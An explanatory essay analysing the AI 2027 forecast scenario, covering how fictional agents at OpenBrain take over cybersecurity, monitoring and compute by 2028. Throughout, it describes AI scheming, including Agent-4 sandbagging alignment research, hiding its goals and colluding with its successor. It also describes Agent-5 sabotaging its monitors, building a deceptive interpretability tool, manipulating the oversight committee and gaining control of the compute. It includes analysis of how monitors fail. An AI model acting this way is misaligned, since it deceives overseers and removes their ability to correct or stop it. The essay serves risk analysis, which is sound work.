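# How AI agents take over a lab's security and compute operations in the AI 2027 scenario

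## What AI 2027 is and how an AI company's computers are controlled

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Between 2025 and the end of 2027, OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) and uses them for its own research. Each generation takes over more of the company's work. By September 2027 the newest model, Agent-4, handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity while secretly working against the company. How much control OpenBrain gives up by giving Agent-4 this job depends on what it means to control an AI company's computers and how much of that control software can hold, which *AI 2027* mostly leaves unexplained.

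### Authors and method

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives 3 April 2025 as its original publication date. Four people wrote the content: Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI; Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student who specialises in forecasting AI chip production. All four belong to the AI Futures Project, then a new nonprofit. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it livelier, which is a reason not to read too much into the wording of any single sentence.

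The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and did it again. They say they were not steering towards any particular outcome. AI 2027 also draws on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts, and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which a group role-plays a crisis.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives somewhat different counts (over 30 runs of the exercise and hundreds of reviewers) and describes how the exercise works. Eight to fourteen people spend four hours playing through the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI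 that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it regards this as the last point in the story "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The exercises can inform a guess about what people would do once such an AI exists, but they aren't evidence that it will exist by April 2027. The handover of cybersecurity to Agent-4 comes five months after that starting point.

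### The year in the title

The scenario's authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive. That was their mode, not their median, which is the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. Kokotajlo and Lifland make this distinction in *Footnotes* to the scenario and add that the authors disagree somewhat among themselves. The mode and median can differ when a forecast has a long tail. As a made-up example, someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other single year, and still put most of the probability after 2030.

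Later additions to the website suggest that many readers missed this. In July 2025 the authors added that an updated model had moved their median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, though 2027 was still a serious possibility. On 22 November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", repeating that 2027 was the mode at publication and that the medians were somewhat later. In December they corrected a wrongly generated graph and mentioned that Lifland's median at publication had been 2030.

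During 2027, OpenBrain's AIs go from mostly doing the job of a research engineer to outdoing all humans at all tasks. AI 2027 gives this pace as roughly a median guess, but says progress could plausibly be five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. It also stresses that the scenario is a prediction, not a recommendation.

### OpenBrain, its agents and the fork

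AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to represent whichever company leads the field, so that it doesn't single out a real one. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, and its main Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also close behind. In early 2026, OpenBrain has the security of a fast-growing technology firm of about 3,000 people. Its computers form a network of data-centre campuses across the United States. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the network's capacity in late 2025 at the equivalent of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a power draw of two gigawatts.

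The five agents are successive AI models, and each name covers the many copies that run at once. Agent-1 (late 2025) is very good at helping with AI research, and the training that teaches it to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. Agent-2 (January 2027) never quite finishes training. In February, Chinese intelligence steals its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Agent-3 (March) codes better than any human and does much of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. Agent-4 (September) is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human thinking speed. It is also adversarially misaligned: its goals differ from those in the Spec, OpenBrain's written statement of how its models should behave, and it knowingly works against the company to pursue its own goals. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve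 Agent-4.

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is working against them, someone has leaked their memo to the *New York Times*, and an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model. The committee keeps using it in the race ending and pulls back in the slowdown ending. The authors first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending, which they found harder, by starting from the same point and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They prefer the choice to slow down but do not endorse either ending as a plan.

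### Running a cluster

A cluster is a large set of chips wired together to share work. Running one mostly means deciding who may do what on it.

Researchers submit more jobs than the machines can run at once, so a scheduling program assigns chips to each job according to priorities that the company sets. In the scenario, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power in June 2027 to run copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. Whoever sets these shares decides which research happens, and could also assign chips to a job that nobody approved.

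Every person and program works through an account, and the account's permissions determine what it can read, run or change. Good practice is to give each account only the permissions its task requires. Root control is the highest level and allows changes to anything on a machine. Granting access is probably the most consequential job on the cluster, since someone who can grant permissions can usually obtain the other permissions too. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect model weights from theft. It recommends that well-defended companies require several people to approve any sensitive use of the weights.

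Defenders also watch outgoing network traffic for anything unusual and limit how fast data can leave. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so a thief has to move a conspicuous amount of data. But the limits can also slow legitimate transfers. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that after the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain shuts most of its external connections but keeps open the links between data centres that train a model together, because they must exchange weights quickly. It adds more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption to those links.

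Finding and patching software flaws is continuous work. RAND cites almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities that came to light in the decade before its study, and attackers often get in through old ones. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw for which a fix had existed for more than two years. Code review is a related task, in which someone other than the author checks a change for mistakes and deliberate back doors before it goes live. Both jobs suit an AI that is good at hacking, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Patching also requires permission to alter software across the whole cluster, so an AI that patches without supervision already holds a good deal of power.

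Last comes the power switch. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on security, defines two degrees of lost control by reference to it. In partial subversion an AI runs unmonitored work on some servers, and people either do not know or cannot regain control without shutting the machines down entirely. In full subversion the AI controls a whole cluster, including the means of switching it on and off, so that people can stop it only by physically altering the equipment. (Dean also puts probabilities on both.)

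Everything on this list except the last resort can be done through software. An administrator can allocate chips, grant access, read traffic logs, install patches and review code remotely, even from another city, and an AI agent with the same permissions could do the same. Administrators normally turn servers off remotely too. People are needed on site to guard the building, search it for unauthorised devices, replace broken parts, pull cables and open circuit breakers.

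Rules built into the hardware, which software cannot later change, fall between the two. RAND recommends hardware limits on how fast data can leave the place where a company stores its weights, and hardware protection for the monitoring logs. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further with a design that combines one-way network links, fixed software and restricted physical access. This design is less flexible, and RAND suggests such centres mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

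In the scenario's August 2027, government and OpenBrain officials agree that data centres should have an emergency shutdown system. AI 2027 does not describe at that point how the system works. If it is a software command, its value depends on who has root control on the day it is used. If it is a person at a breaker, it is much harder to subvert from inside the network, but OpenBrain would need a crew at each of its campuses, which are spread across a continent.

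### RAND's five security levels

AI 2027 measures OpenBrain's defences on a scale from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined five security levels by the strongest class of attacker that a company can probably withstand. Dean restates the classes with the budgets and team sizes below, but gives no headcount for the two lowest.

| Level | Strongest attacker withstood | Attacker's budget | Duration | Team size |
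|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Several days | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Several months | About 10 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | About a year | About 100 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 |

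Each security level demands much more than the one before. SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary good practice everywhere. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software safeguards or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. At SL5, weights that are not in production use stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* is an effort to write a standard for it. The experts agreed fairly well about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

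Dean defines the levels more exactly. A company has reached a level for its weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing them in less than two months. He rates algorithmic secrets separately, because a valuable research idea may fit into a kilobyte of text or an employee's memory. RAND later added five further levels for such ideas to its own framework, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and SL3 by the middle of that year, and it reaches level 4 for its weights only after China has stolen Agent-2.

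The scale measures protection against theft by people, whether outsiders or company insiders. RAND's attackers do not include an AI that the company itself has given administrator permissions. OpenBrain could therefore move up the scale while Agent-4 gained control of its machines. Moving up might even speed that transfer of control. RAND's experts worried a great deal about insiders, and Dean expects that automating research will let OpenBrain cut the number of employees with access to its recent secrets from about 2,000 to about 100. That would leave fewer people who could leak secrets, but also fewer who could notice what the AIs are doing. Some of RAND's measures, such as isolated networks and hardware limits on outgoing data, do protect against both theft and loss of control to an AI.

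### What a scenario is evidence for

A scenario can test whether a chain of events is coherent. In AI 2027, Agent-4 gets the cybersecurity job because it is the best hacker available and because the company, after one theft, is afraid of another. Each step gives someone a reason to take the next, and nobody has to behave absurdly. Laying out the steps also lets a critic identify one that fails. AI 2027 itself identifies a step that could fail. If the AIs that automate research still reason in mostly honest, readable English, misalignment becomes much easier to notice, and the story would be significantly different and more optimistic.

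The story cannot show how likely its chain of events is. If the chain has six links, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a probability of $0.8^6$, or about 26%, even though each link is likely. Vivid detail tends to hide this, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but can only make it less probable. A low probability for this chain doesn't make the outcome unlikely, because an AI could come to control a company's computers by many other routes, and the probability of that outcome is the sum over all of them.

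Kokotajlo's record gives some further reason to take AI 2027 seriously. In a shorter scenario written in 2021, he got many things wrong, by the authors' account, but foresaw models that reason step by step in text, sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. However, one earlier scenario is a small sample, and it covered years when AIs were not yet doing much of the research.

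The tabletop exercises cannot supply the missing probabilities either. Most runs end in superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others, and a few runs escalate to world war. A tally of these results would measure what the players found plausible over four hours, starting from a situation the authors chose.

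## Which security and computing tasks the agents hold by September 2027

OpenBrain's agents take on security and computing duties one at a time between February and September 2027. "AI 2027" never describes a meeting where the company decides to hand over this work, and it mentions several duties only in passing or in a footnote. The table lists them in the order of the story.

| Month (2027) | Agent | Task | Who checks the work |
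|---|---|---|---|
| February | Agent-1 | Watches network traffic and reports anything unusual | Company leaders, who receive the alerts |
| April | Agent-2 | Supervises Agent-3 and, with other weaker models, monitors its output | People, who can read only a small part |
| June | Agent-3 | Writes, tests and pushes code | Researchers, through high-level feedback; weaker models, including Agent-2 |
| June | Agent-3 | Decides how much computing effort each of its own tasks gets | Not stated |
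| From June | Agent-3 | Suggests how to allocate the company's resources | The people it advises |
| August | None named | Emergency shutdown of data centres | Not stated |
| September | Agent-3 | Tests Agent-4's alignment and reviews its code | People, who receive the reports |
| September | Agent-4 | Handles cybersecurity | Agent-3, which reviews every line of code |

From April on, the main check on each new model is the model before it.

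### From one alarm to a workforce

In early 2026, people still handle security at OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the security team at about 5% of the staff, which would be roughly 150 people in a company of 3,000. The team is highly capable but mostly can't impose measures that would slow research.

The first security duty that AI 2027 gives an agent is modest. Early one morning in February 2027, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors traffic detects an unusual transfer, which turns out to be China stealing Agent-2's weights. It alerts OpenBrain's leaders, who tell the White House. Nothing suggests that Agent-1 has permission to block a transfer, and its alarm doesn't prevent the theft. The AI Futures Project imagines the active part of the theft taking less than two hours, with the thieves fooling the live monitoring or switching it off. That fits a little awkwardly with Agent-1's alarm,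 unless the alarm comes when most of the data has already gone. The government first responds by adding military and intelligence personnel, not AIs, to OpenBrain's security team.

By April, Agent-3 does in a day what people need several days to double-check, and it produces so much text that they can read only a small fraction of it. Weaker models, including Agent-2, therefore read it for them. These models would notice if Agent-3 were obviously writing a back door into some code. They can also check whether Agent-3 is consistent, because OpenBrain can erase an agent's memory. An Agent-2 supervisor can ask Agent-3 to run an experiment, wipe its memory, and then present the same problem as a purely intellectual exercise. If the answers differ, the supervisor reports the discrepancy to a person.

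This makes the workload manageable, but AI 2027 notes that it also widens the intellectual gap between supervisor and supervised. The gap probably does little damage in April, because Agent-3 isn't scheming against OpenBrain. It is trying to produce work that looks good to the company, which isn't always good work. But OpenBrain can't confirm that it isn't scheming, because Agent-3's behaviour in tests fits equally well with the theory that it has absorbed the Spec and the theory that it is biding its time.

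A supervisor could also report to very few people. When OpenBrain restricts knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities in January, AI 2027 puts 200 company researchers in the inner circle. Only 25 of them work on security, monitoring and control, and ten on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the intended goals. In May the government requires security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they might leak. Those employees would presumably have been among the quickest to question a monitoring report.

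In June, about 250,000 copies of Agent-3 are at work writing code, testing it and adding it to the shared code the company uses. AI 2027 describes this work as autonomous. Researchers still matter, since progress would slow by half without them, but they spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs have produced.

Agent-3 also controls its own inference, the computing work of running a trained model. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that it decides how much effort to spend on a task based on the task's importance and difficulty. It can think for longer, plan several steps ahead, make many attempts and keep the best one, or start more copies of itself to get through a bottleneck. By deciding how many copies to run, it already does a small part of the work of a cluster's scheduling program. Presumably it does so within the 6% of computing power that OpenBrain sets aside for it, though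 AI 2027 doesn't say what enforces that limit.

Over the following months, Agent-3 also starts to advise on strategy, including how to divide resources. People are sceptical at first, but become less so as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. That record is weaker evidence for the quality of its advice on decisions whose effects are hard to measure, where it still tends to tell people what they want to hear.

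### No agent runs the cluster, as far as the authors say

In its account of events up to September 2027, AI 2027 never says that an AI agent administers OpenBrain's cluster. No passage puts an agent in charge of the job scheduler, lets one grant accounts and permissions, or gives one the power switch. The closest statement is that Agent-4 "now exercises significant control over OpenBrain's day-to-day operation". That could include running the machines, or it could mean that Agent-4 does nearly all of the research and people follow its lead. The intended meaning may well be that Agent-4 manages the cluster, but that is an inference.

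The clearest example of an agent doing cluster work comes from China. DeepCent has to combine many kinds of chips, some of which are hard to connect efficiently, so its training code is slower and fails more often than the American code. It also lags in scheduling jobs and feeding data to the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland call fixing these problems a great task for the newly stolen Agent-2, because it mostly takes effort and testing. Within about a month, DeepCent's machines are up and busy for only a slightly smaller share of the time than American ones.

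AI 2027 treats Agent-2, which is two generations older than Agent-4, as capable of a good deal of cluster engineering, and DeepCent uses it for that work. OpenBrain has better agents and is desperate for computing power, so it would be odd if it never used them for the same purpose. But improving a scheduling program is different from having the authority to decide whose job runs, and AI 2027 doesn't mention DeepCent giving Agent-2 that authority.

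The emergency shutdown system of August 2027 leaves a similar gap. A small group of officials has to plan for an AI going rogue, though most of them consider this unlikely. The intelligence agencies worry mainly that such an AI would escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary. Nobody is sure how to prevent this, but the system would cover any data centre "where anything suspicious is detected".

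AI 2027 doesn't explain who does the detecting. One month later, copies of Agent-4 are watching the network for suspicious activity. If the decision to shut down depends on alarms from that monitoring, Agent-4 could prevent a shutdown by not raising the alarm, without needing access to the power switch. The scenario doesn't make this connection, and it wouldn't hold if there were a separate detection system outside Agent-4's reach.

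### Agent-4's security job

The scenario's main text covers Agent-4's security role in one sentence, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the work in a footnote. Some copies of Agent-4 watch the network for suspicious traffic and other signs of an attack. Others constantly run penetration tests, attacking OpenBrain's own network to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. Other copies patch the weaknesses these tests reveal.

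This is a complete cycle, from finding a flaw to repairing it, and one model performs every part. Agent-1's job in February was to tell people about a problem. Agent-4 can change the systems it is protecting. It also learns of each new weakness before anyone else at the company, and a weakness that it chose not to report would stay open without anybody knowing. (The authors don't describe Agent-4 doing this in September. The possibility follows from the way they have arranged the work.)

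Dividing the work among copies of Agent-4 doesn't provide much of a check either. In a human security team, the person who tests a system and the person who repairs it can have different loyalties, and one may report the other. The copies of Agent-4 share the same weights and, in the scenario, largely the same aims. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the collective as far more uniform and much less factional than any human organisation. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and extend its influence.

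AI 2027 calls the assignment a natural choice because Agent-4 is superhuman at hacking and the risk of Chinese infiltration is extreme.

Both reasons make sense within the story. OpenBrain has already lost one model to China. In August wiretaps expose the last Chinese spy at the company, and some of China's leaders respond by proposing another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data centre. The attackers also have capable AIs. Dean estimates that in August 2027 DeepCent's best AI can do as much hacking as a top team of 60 people could do in a working day, while OpenBrain's best can match a team of 250. Human defenders would struggle against such attackers without AI help. He also expects both sides to keep finding new attacks while friendly agents keep devising new defences, so there is never a time when people could comfortably take the work back.

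But both reasons concern threats from outside. The better an AI is at hacking, the more useful it is against China and the more dangerous it is if its own goals are wrong. OpenBrain considers only the usefulness when it fills the job. Whether a real company would make the same choice is one of the main disputes about the scenario. A similar problem affects the security code. Dean suggests that by the time an AI is far better than people at cybersecurity, it may have written most of the security code that a data centre runs.

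Agent-4 doesn't use its position to escape. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it would lose more than it gained, since people would eventually notice, and an agent that stays and behaves well receives more responsibility and the chance to design its successor. They admit they could be wrong. Designing a loyal successor might prove too difficult, for instance, or the penalty for a failed escape might be mild because the company is in such a hurry. They also mention that copies outside the data centres could move faster because they would no longer need human approval, which implies that inside OpenBrain people still have to approve at least some of what Agent-4 does. They don't say whether this includes security patches.

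### How much of Agent-4's work the monitors can check

The main safeguard in September is a large number of Agent-3 monitors that check every line of code and report anything suspicious to people. In another footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much of Agent-4's activity such monitoring can cover. They suppose that OpenBrain devotes 1% of its computing power to monitoring and uses a distilled monitor (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) that needs a tenth as much computing power to run as Agent-4. OpenBrain can then check one tenth of Agent-4's forward passes. A forward pass is one run through the network, which in an ordinary language model produces one more word or piece of a word.

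This is compatible with a check on every line of code, because most of an agent's forward passes go into reasoning and relatively few produce code. The authors give no formula, but their example implies one:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{m}{c \times s}$$

Here $m$ is the share of all computing power that goes to monitoring, $c$ is the cost of running the monitor relative to the model it watches, and $s$ is the share of all computing power that runs the watched model. The authors' answer of one tenth requires $s$ to be 100%:

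$$\frac{0.01}{0.1 \times 1} = 0.1$$

In other words, they calculate as if Agent-4 took up all of OpenBrain's computing power. Elsewhere in the scenario the share is much smaller. In June the copies of Agent-3 run on 6%. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, gives research agents 6% in every quarter of 2027, so the figure should hold for Agent-4 in September too. The formula then gives

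$$\frac{0.01}{0.1 \times 0.06} \approx 1.67$$

which is more than full coverage. The monitor could check everything once and two thirds of it a second time. This result, like the others below, is a recalculation from the authors' inputs and not a figure that they published.

The size of the monitoring budget is also uncertain. Dean allots monitoring 3% of computing power in the third quarter of 2027. He says he assumed that a monitor using a tenth as much computing power checks about half of everything, so he added the shares for research agents and outside customers and divided by 20. For that quarter, the calculation gives (6% + 18%) / 20, or 1.2%, so the 3% must include something else. He describes this part of the supplement as a best guess rather than an informed forecast, so the exact number is unreliable.

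Agent-4 might also use more than the 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. OpenBrain spends 22% that quarter on generating training data and another 22% on training runs, and some of this work would involve Agent-4. Counting all of it would raise Agent-4's share to 50%, which is probably too high. The table shows how the result changes with Agent-4's share, assuming throughout that the monitor uses a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4.

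| Monitoring budget | Share of computing power running Agent-4 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% (the authors' example) | 10% |
| 1% | 50% (research, data generation and training) | 20% |
| 1% | 6% (research only) | 167% |
| 3% | 50% | 60% |
| 3% | 6% | 500% |

The monitor's cost matters just as much. A full-sized Agent-3 might not be cheaper to run than Agent-4. Dean expects the average model in use to shrink from 10 trillion parameters in the second quarter to 5 trillion in the third, as research makes models more efficient. If Agent-3 is the larger size, Agent-4 is the smaller, and cost is proportional to size, then Agent-3 costs twice as much to run. A budget of 1% would then cover only about 8% of Agent-4's research work. A smaller monitor could cover more of that work but would be less capable.

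The main difficulty is recognising bad steps, rather than checking enough of them. Suppose a forbidden project takes Agent-4 fifty steps, and a monitor checks a random tenth of all steps but recognises every bad one it checks. The chance that it catches at least one is $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. For a monitor that checks every step but recognises only one bad step in a thousand, the chance is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, about 5%. The second monitor would probably do even worse in practice, because this calculation treats each step as a fresh chance, whereas a monitor that misses a trick once is likely to miss it every time.

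OpenBrain is much closer to the second case. Agent-4 reasons in what AI 2027 calls neuralese, strings of numbers that the model passes back to itself instead of written words. Agent-3 finds Agent-4's neuralese as incomprehensible as people find Agent-3's. Agent-4 is also much more capable than Agent-3, which monitors it, and knows what looks good to Agent-3. With more computing power, Agent-3 could look at more of Agent-4's reasoning but wouldn't understand any more of it.

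OpenBrain already ran into this problem during training, when copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 together graded Agent-4's behaviour. Once Agent-3 could no longer judge the work properly, OpenBrain could only hope that Agent-4 would supervise itself. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, this fails and nobody notices. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that a more careful setup might have worked.

### How Agent-4 comes under suspicion

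OpenBrain does catch Agent-4, in a sense, and mostly with methods that don't require anyone to follow its reasoning.

One of them is to add noise (small random disturbances) to copies of the model, which normally makes a model worse at its task. Agent-3 finds that noise makes Agent-4 better at some alignment tasks, though not at most other tasks. A likely explanation is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Doing a job slightly badly without anyone noticing takes skill, and noise can disrupt that effort while leaving the model with enough ability to do the job well.

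According to the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 holds back on the small part of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose it, and on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it. It does most other work as instructed, because people would notice a drop in its usefulness and train the behaviour away. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-4 anticipates the noise test, so it also sandbags on some unrelated tasks that it expects the testers to use for comparison. It guesses the wrong tasks. If it had picked the right ones, noise would have improved its performance on both groups of tasks, and the alignment tasks wouldn't have stood out.

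The other main clue comes from interpretability probes, which are detectors that OpenBrain trains on many examples of bad behaviour, such as plotting against people or planting back doors. They detect similar patterns in the network's internal activity, so they can work even when nobody can read the neuralese. The probes suggest that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover quite a lot.

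Agent-4 does a great deal of alignment research, which is partly about deception and takeover, so its work could explain some of the warnings. That is a weaker explanation for warnings that appear during unrelated tasks, but the probes also produce false positives, where the model is doing nothing wrong, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every warning is one of these. Even a good detector would produce many at this scale. If OpenBrain probed each of the 300,000 copies once a day, and one check in a thousand gave a false warning, it would see 300 false warnings a day. (Both rates are invented for illustration.)

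The safety team's third kind of evidence comes from models it deliberately made adversarial to study them. Training doesn't reliably remove these models' bad goals, and OpenBrain's tests don't reliably reveal them. Good behaviour from Agent-4 is therefore not very reassuring, though this evidence doesn't show that Agent-4 has bad goals too.

Other methods fail. Tracing the network's behaviour circuit by circuit is too hard even for Agent-3. OpenBrain also sets traps in which Agent-4 seems able to misbehave unobserved, but these are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well. Agent-3 runs these tests, and AI 2027 describes it as too short-sighted to think carefully about whether they give people an accurate picture.

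The concerned researchers write a memo arguing that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably detect or remove scheming, and that several seemingly independent signs suggest it is happening. Their colleagues can accept these facts and still disagree about what to do, as some rough arithmetic shows. If someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Agent-4 is working against the company, and considers the noise results and the probe warnings each three times as likely if it is, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%. That is alarming for a system that guards the network, but it is not proof. The calculation also assumes that the two signs are independent. If some harmless quirk of Agent-4's alignment work could produce both, the right figure is lower.

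The evidence against Agent-4 stays circumstantial because OpenBrain never observes an act of sabotage. Agent-4 makes no attempt to escape, and it sandbags by doing slightly worse work than it could, which is hard to tell from honest failure. A confession in its reasoning would be direct evidence, but it reasons in neuralese, which humans can't easily read.

Kokotajlo and Lifland consider it very plausible that a real company wouldn't get this far. Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at coding and AI research, and they don't know how much effort or expertise the leading company would devote to catching it. They also don't know how much an AI like this would need to sandbag or lie to make its successor loyal to itself. If it needed to do very little, the company would have less evidence to find.

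Colleagues who are less worried reply that the probes and the tests both raise false alarms. They add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm, because Agent-3 is monitoring it and the data centres are secure. But by September Agent-4 is responsible for securing those data centres, so relying on their security to contain it assumes that it does this job honestly, which is the point in dispute. Agent-3 is also less capable than Agent-4, which makes its monitoring less reliable.

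The safety team wants OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until the team has done more tests. In the meantime, it proposes bringing back Agent-3 to design a more transparent system, even if that system is less capable. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate to give up their lead on the evidence so far, because DeepCent is only two months behind. The question goes to the Oversight Committee in October. Stopping Agent-4 would also remove the company's main defence against Chinese hackers, and AI 2027 doesn't say who would guard the network in its place.

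## What the agents do with these powers in the two endings

In October 2027 the Oversight Committee must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The safety researchers again ask the company to stop, and add that the entire project now depends on Agent-4. Their opponents, including some executives, reply that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They say sabotage would probably require military strikes. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which OpenBrain adds safety training, improves monitoring and continues at nearly full speed.

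The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so two members changing their minds would switch the story from one branch to the other. In both, Agent-4 is guarding the network on the day of the vote.

### Race ending: Agent-4 designs its successor

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain edits the Spec and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 keeps the same goals and is more careful not to reveal them. The warning signs go away, and the company's leaders mistakenly conclude that they have dealt with the risk.

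Agent-4's main job is now research towards Agent-5, which it wants to make loyal to itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that research on giving a model Agent-4's goals looks very much like research on giving it the Spec's goals, so Agent-4 does most of this work openly, even under supervision. It hides the rest through obfuscation "and perhaps even hacking in some cases".

AI 2027 also judges, relying on its security forecast, that Agent-4 could more likely than not find flaws in the servers it runs on and gain root control of some of them. It might then control what people see on their screens. This is a claim about what Agent-4 could do in October, and the story never shows it seizing the servers. A footnote about the following month states that the data centre "hasn't yet been compromised". The two statements are compatible if Agent-4 leaves the flaws alone, or if it takes over a few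 servers and the footnote refers to the data centre as a whole. Agent-4 may not need control of the servers, since it can hide a good deal of forbidden research in its neuralese.

The weaker models that monitor Agent-4 can read most of its research, understand some of it, and flag some of its lies. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 claims that the work is too complicated for them, which is true of some of it, and gives needlessly confusing answers. The alignment team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones. Copies of Agent-3 can code experiments quickly, but the team can't trust them to tell a good solution from one that only looks good, so progress depends on the judgement of the team's ten or so researchers.

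### Agent-5 and its monitors

In November Agent-4 works out how its own network functions. It untangles the circuits and rewrites much of itself as code, creating Agent-5. After some debate about alignment and control, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 inside the company, where 400,000 copies share one memory.

Agents 2, 3 and 4 are supposed to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-4 is colluding with it and the other two are obsolete. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system and is trying to sabotage it. AI 2027 doesn't explain how Agent-5 got the design work. OpenBrain may have assigned the work to its best engineer, just as it gave cybersecurity to Agent-4.

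Most of the monitoring of Agent-5 falls to Agent-2, the weakest of the three, which is affordable to run but hopelessly outmatched. Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and Kokotajlo and Lifland remark that it is hard to justify spending more on a less intelligent AI. As an invented example, suppose Agent-3 needs four times as much computing power as Agent-5, which uses 6% of OpenBrain's total. Having Agent-3 check everything Agent-5 does would then take 24% of the company's computing power in the middle of a race.

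By this stage OpenBrain has no trustworthy AI capable of building a better monitor. The company could in principle use the techniques behind Agent-5 to make a cheaper and smarter Agent-3, but Agent-3 doesn't understand those techniques well enough to apply them, and asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to build their own monitor would defeat its purpose.

People can still read all the code, though they can't understand it. Agent-5 could show them fake code instead, but it judges the risk of discovery too high and has little need to.

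Agent-5's more effective deception is an interpretability tool, meant to reveal what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist. OpenBrain can test the tool only on models whose thoughts it already knows by some other means. If the tool passes 300 tests without an error, a standard statistical rule puts its true error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence, but that rule assumes that later uses resemble the tests. Agent-5 designed the tool to fail in the one case nobody can check, so the 300 successes are almost no evidence that it reports Agent-5's thoughts accurately.

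Agent-5 has also learned company politics from OpenBrain's internal messages and email. It uses this knowledge to make sure the committee sees no evidence that would lead the committee to stop the project, and to supply plenty of evidence that would earn Agent-5 more responsibility.

### How permission becomes control

Agent-5 gets its first explicit authority over data centres by asking for it. Copies of Agent-5 prepare demonstrations of how, with more freedom, they could improve power plants and data centres, develop products, lobby the government, help with defence research and carry out cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted, and OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas while keeping the monitoring system in place. AI 2027 doesn't specify whether this autonomy includes assigning chips to jobs, granting accounts or operating the power controls.

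By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has "complete control over OpenBrain's compute". It still formally needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities nearly always accept its recommendations. Copies of Agents 2 to 5 still monitor it, but it has completely subverted the monitoring. AI 2027 includes no scene between November and mid-2028 in which Agent-5 takes over the cluster. The most likely reading is that it gains control through many small permissions, although the scenario mostly covers politics and the economy in those months.

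People have several chances to stop this, and the table gives the ones that bear on security and computing.

| Time | What people could still do | Why they don't |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Stop using Agent-4 | The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind |
| October to November | Investigate the lies that weaker models flag | Leaders ignore the alignment team's memos |
| November | Accept China's offer of a treaty to pause, with large concessions | The company and the President think they are winning |
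| November | Refuse Agent-5 more autonomy | Nothing bad has happened since the vote |
| December | Shut Agent-5 down | Its users depend on it, and the case against it is circumstantial |

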